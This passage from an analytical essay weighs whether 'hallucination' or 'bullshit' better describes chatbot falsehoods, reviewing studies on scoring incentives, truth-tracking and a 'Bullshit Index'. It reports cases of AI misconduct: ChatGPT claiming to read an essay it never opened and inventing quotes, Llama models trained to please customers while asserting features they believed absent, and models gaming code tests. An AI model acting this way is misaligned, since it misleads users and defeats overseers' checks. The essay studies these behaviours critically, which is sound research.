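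That same month, though, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims and treated fake content as real, both before and after Full Fact had written about that material. Only the later errors support the authors' argument, because by then the models could have found a correction online.

These studies used different kinds of questions and tested finished products, so they don't show a trend or isolate how much search contributes. Still, they make it hard to argue that connecting chatbots to sources has failed. Many errors remain, and the sourcing errors fit the authors' account fairly well. The authors predicted that a model would use retrieved text to make its reply more convincing, and a real link attached to a claim the page doesn't support is a milder version of the fake court case.

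The authors also doubted that training models to reason step by step would help, but at least one example counts against this. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells out the word and reliably gets the correct answer, one.

However, none of this is strong evidence that "hallucination" is the right word. A bluffing student's answers will also improve if you give her the textbook. Better sources help whether the problem is bad perception or a habit of making things up, so we can't infer from their success which one it is.

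### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, a group of four, three of whom worked at OpenAI, keep the word "hallucination", though they say the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". They trace it to two stages of training.

The first is the stage in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Imagine giving the model a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

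rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting.

This holds if there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones, and if the model's probabilities match the training text in a certain weak sense, as they tend to after this kind of training. A good model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

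Court citations probably combine the two. Their format is regular, which is why the fake ones looked right, but you can't tell from the format which names and numbers belong to a real case.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues think the standard tests discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

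Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and its best candidate has a 30 per cent chance of being a real, relevant case. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were 1 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* on tests and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2.) A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the chatbot scores higher by answering "I don't know".

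| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Real models show the same effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the other 52 per cent. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if we take off one point for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

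In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and gave an answer only if it judged the two consistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so developers seeking a high score would have had a reason not to use it. When the questions stated how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions, the remedy raised scores at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

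This diagnosis supports the authors' case against "hallucination" because it explains false output without any malfunction. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), a column in the student newspaper The Bachelor, draws that lesson from it. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and a student trying to sound knowledgeable about a book she hasn't read is a standard example of a bullshitter.

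Kalai and colleagues' account weakens the case for "bullshit". A test that gives points only for right answers rewards truth, so it isn't indifferent to truth, but it encourages guessing because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. A student who guesses on such a test wants to be right and loses nothing by being wrong. Kalai and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction, which Slater and his co-authors see as the source of the problem.

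Developers choose which test scores to pursue, so they are still responsible for the behaviour the authors object to, even if the tests encourage it. But if the tests do encourage it, developers can probably change it. A model that declines to answer more than half the questions on a test doesn't fit Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter well.

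## Is a chatbot indifferent to truth? Objections and evidence

In their argument by cases, the authors say that if ChatGPT has no mind, it is indifferent to truth simply because it has no attitude to truth at all. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, examines this step in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She thinks the authors are broadly right to connect chatbots with bullshitting. She mentions the objection that indifference is itself an attitude, like that of a juror who has heard the evidence and doesn't care who did it, but she doesn't pursue it. Her own objection is that a bullshitter has to be a speaker.

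### Can something without intentions speak?

Philosophers usually hold that people say something only if they have the right kind of intention. Stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi" without greeting anyone. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it may not be saying anything either, in which case it can't be indifferent to whether what it says is true. The possibility that ChatGPT has no mind, which made it easy to argue that its output is bullshit, is therefore also a reason to doubt that argument.

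*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* partly resolves this problem for Slater and his co-authors, since it holds that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false whatever the program intends. But it deliberately leaves open whether the chatbot itself means anything or performs a speech act. The paper therefore allows for false sentences without establishing that there is a speaker, and their definition of bullshit mentions one.

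As a repair, Fisher proposes that a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it hasn't first assessed for truth or falsity. This definition doesn't mention speakers or attitudes. It also excludes stories and poems, because someone who asks for fiction isn't seeking facts.

Slater and his co-authors could accept this definition and keep most of what they care about. But they would have to give up the claim that everything a chatbot states is bullshit, because a program without a mind can still check its answers.

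### What counts as checking?

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT said it happened in the summer of 1992, at a local event with photographers, and that Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it replied that there was no record of this happening.

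ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but she admits in a footnote that it probably hadn't, because other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts. ChatGPT also picks its words partly at random, so it can give two different replies by chance. We can therefore learn little about ChatGPT from the test, though it does illustrate the difference she has in mind.

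Fisher concludes that a model isn't bullshitting if it checks a statement against outside sources before releasing it, or replaces its own text with information it has retrieved. This holds even if the statement is false or the sources are poor. Someone who repeats what they read in a bad newspaper is misinformed, which is a different fault. Fisher thinks a model that checked its statements and released only the false ones would be closer to lying.

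The authors' best reply is that the checker is often another language model. If it approves a statement only because "supported" is a likely next word, the check adds little. But the reply can't rest on the checker's lack of concern for truth, since a calculator doesn't care about truth either and can still check a sum. What matters is whether the result of the check depends on the facts, and whether the chatbot's answer depends on that result.

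A case from 2025 supports the argument better. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* recounts how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She sent a link, and ChatGPT called the piece "stunning" without having opened it. When she asked whether it was reading her work, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. This is mindless bullshitting by Fisher's definition. It also comes close to hard bullshit because ChatGPT misdescribed what it was doing, although nothing in the exchange shows that it intended to mislead her.

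### A word that fits every answer

Gunkel and Coghlan published another critique in 2025, which Wyatt discussed in his talk at a philosophy conference in New Zealand in July 2026. They agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they find it misleading to call them wholly indifferent to truth, because developers tune many models for correctness and these models seem to track truth to some extent. They also think that comparing the program with a human bullshitter humanises it, because the human could have cared about the truth and the program perhaps can't. Finally, they object that if every output is bullshit, the word doesn't distinguish bad outputs from good ones.

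Slater and his co-authors have a process-based account, in which something is bullshit because of how it was produced. Gunkel and Coghlan want an output-based account, in which it is bullshit because of flaws in the text itself, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or shallowness.

Wyatt supplies the detail by adapting the work of Cova (2024), whose example of bullshit is a restaurant that sells sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". For Cova, bullshit seems to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find it much less interesting. Wyatt simplifies this, proposing that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

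Wyatt applies this to two cases. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five articles on deflationary theories of truth from the past ten years, and none of the articles it lists exists. The list didn't help him find articles, so it counts as bullshit. In the second, Claude's referee report helps him improve his draft, so it doesn't. He then defines bullshitting as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He concludes that chatbots do this only some of the time, and are bullshitters in a rather weak sense.

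This fits how most people would describe the two cases, but it also counts honest failures as bullshit. Suppose a librarian looks up a book carefully and sends a reader to a shelf that somebody cleared that morning. Her directions don't further any of the reader's aims, yet nobody would call them bullshit. Frankfurt's account handles this case better because it classifies a statement by how the speaker came to make it.

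The authors can also accept that the referee report was both bullshit and useful. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a bored gallery visitor who wants to sound clever. He tells his companion that the village behind Monet's haystacks depicts both stasis and change. The companion studies the painting and decides he is right. She has learned something from bullshit, because she could see for herself whether it was true. Wyatt could likewise reread his draft to see whether it had the flaws the report described.

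This makes the paper's conclusion less strange, but the word "bullshit" still applies to every answer a chatbot gives. Landes offers more practical advice, telling users to rely on chatbots only for things they can check themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs or a moral argument is good.

Cova's menu is also an example of bullshit that tracks truth, since the name of the dish isn't random and an experienced diner could guess what is in it. But the menu is bullshit because it makes sardines sound grander than they are, so the authors can't use it to answer the objection about tracking truth without giving up indifference as what defines bullshit.

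### A compass and a motive

Routledge thinks these earlier critics don't fully address the authors' argument on its own terms. This criticism is fair to Gunkel and Coghlan, who replace the definition, but less fair to Fisher, who accepts their reading of "indifference" before she objects.

Routledge's own objection is that a language model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps us find geographic north even though it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. How well this works in general depends on the training text and on later fine-tuning.

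The authors already accept that likely sentences are often true, and they can reply that a human bullshitter may also be right more often than chance. They can also point to cases where the indirect link to truth fails. As one reader commented under Routledge's article, a compass becomes erratic near the pole. A navigator can notice the erratic needle, but a chatbot's user may get no such warning, because the chatbot can give an invented court case as smoothly as it completes "Romeo and Juliet". This reply is strong for the ChatGPT of 2023 but weaker for newer models that decline many of the questions they can't answer.

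Routledge also objects that chatbots lack the ulterior motive he thinks bullshit needs. Slater and his co-authors can reply that soft bullshit doesn't require a motive to mislead, and that Fania Pascal doesn't seem to have had one.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu had suggested another answer in 2023. They wrote that somebody must have an intention, but that it can be the people who design a program to impress its users "without taking care to maximize the truth". The column in The Bachelor objects that the people who make language models surely do care about truth. If so, Bergstrom and Ogbunu's charge could be fair to one chatbot and unfair to another, depending on how much care each company takes.

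*The Polite Liar* describes "bullshit without bullshitter", which requires no motive. In one of its examples, from October 2024, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 in the afternoon, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock. According to the paper, human raters favour fluent, helpful and confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so developers who train on those ratings build indifference to truth into the reward.

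This is probably the authors' best defence. It answers Routledge's point about motive and Gunkel and Coghlan's complaint about humanising the program, since it doesn't need anyone to be the bullshitter. But the claim that the reward contains nothing about truth is too strong. A rater who knows the capital of Australia will presumably mark down "Sydney", and the paper itself mentions that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles.

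The defence also changes the authors' conclusion. *The Polite Liar* proposes rewarding models for citing sources, for expressing doubt in proportion to the evidence, and for refusing to answer when they have none. If that worked, the output would stop being bullshit, even though the program would have no more of a mind than before.

The paper's point about doubt applies even to a model whose estimates are accurate. If a model gives each of 50 trivia answers a 70 per cent chance of being right and gets 35 of them right, its estimates match its results. But if it states all 50 answers flatly, the reader can't tell that any of them are doubtful, because the model's estimates don't affect what it asserts.

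### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit*, by researchers at Princeton and Berkeley, measures how far a model's assertions depend on its own estimates of what is true. To get an estimate, the researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the probability it gives to the answer "true". They call this its internal belief. They then compare the beliefs with what the model claims, using a score called the Bullshit Index:

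Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true. The result, *r*, is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the others, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the 0.9 and 0.1 statements and denies the other two, *r* is zero and the index is 1, which means total indifference. If it asserts the two unlikely statements and denies the others, *r* is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. That low score matches Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, is guided by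 what he thinks is true.

However, the formula can't score a salesman who answers yes to everything, even though he seems like a good example of a bullshitter. He denies no statements, so μ₀ can't be calculated.

The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information that the product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no details about it. There were 3,600 such scenarios. The researchers tested two small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature this often:

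| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No details | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and since the index can't go above 1, it must have been about 0.72 or lower before the training.

The researchers found that the training did little to reduce the accuracy of the model's estimates of which products had the feature. It mostly stopped the model from reporting what those estimates indicated. This is some evidence that a model can hold information about what is true and leave it out of its answers. However, the researchers measured the model's "internal belief" from its response to a different question, not by examining the program's internal workings.

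The training was also closer to teaching high-pressure sales than to training a general assistant, so the size of the effect may be different in ChatGPT. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.987 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 0.952, which is close to total indifference. But many of the scenarios asked the models to sell or recommend something with a known fault. The correlations printed beside these scores, −0.13 and −0.48, don't fit the formula. The decimal points are probably misplaced, since −0.013 and −0.048 would give exactly the published scores.

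The study supports the authors' choice of word but is hard to reconcile with their argument. It treats models as agents with beliefs, whereas the easier of the argument's two cases supposes that ChatGPT has no mind. A score below 1 also means that a model's claims depend partly on its estimates. If the index measures indifference, indifference comes in degrees, and something that can't care about truth shouldn't be able to score 0.7.

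The authors could reply that a program has no beliefs and that the index only compares one kind of output with another, but then they could no longer use the study as evidence for their argument. A better reply would be that the index measures how far training has pushed a program towards pleasing answers and away from accurate ones. But the size of this effect differs between models, and in this experiment it came mainly from later training rather than next-word prediction.

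### Training on answers that a program can check

Hicks, Humphries and Slater have defended their position since 2024. Hicks argues for it in the Shaping Opinion interview *ChatGPT is Bullshit, with Michael Hicks*, and in their 2026 reply to Licon all three attribute the bullshit to the way chatbots generate text. Chatbots still write one token after another, but developers now use different rewards to train them.

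In mathematics and programming, developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and have another program check each attempt, either by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A well-written solution with the wrong answer gets no reward. DeepSeek relied heavily on this method to train R1, the model that counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly.

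When developers select a language model for correct answers, they undermine the premise that such models are built to be convincing rather than accurate. Slater and his co-authors inferred ChatGPT's function from what its developers had selected it for. By the same reasoning, at least part of this model's function is to give correct answers.

The authors could object that the checker rewards whatever passes the check. A model may learn to write code that passes the tests without doing its job, just as a student may cram past papers without understanding the subject. That is a real problem, but it is different from trying to sound convincing to a reader. A stronger objection is that nobody has a reliable automatic checker for most questions about history, politics or people's lives, so the authors' premise is safer there.

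The mathematical proofs of 2026 are harder for Slater and his co-authors to explain. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude, one of the chatbots that "ChatGPT is bullshit" mentions by name. Claude's paper settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. These checkers accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however persuasive the writing is.

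If the chatbot is indifferent to truth, this proof is bullshit by the 2024 definition. The authors could say that the proof checker did the verifying, like a student who looks up the references in a chatbot's essay. That explains why we can trust the proof, but not how the model found it. There are far more ways to write a convincing wrong proof than a correct one, so a program built only to convince would be very unlikely to solve a problem like this. Such a proof would be strong evidence that the training rewarded more than plausible prose, though it wouldn't reveal how developers had trained the model.

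In 2024, the authors doubted that a model trained in step-by-step reasoning would still be a large language model. They could therefore say that a chatbot able to find such proofs is the "broader form of AI" they had in mind and that their argument never covered it. But OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their newer systems as ChatGPT and Claude, so the authors would need a new argument to show that what people now call ChatGPT is bullshit.
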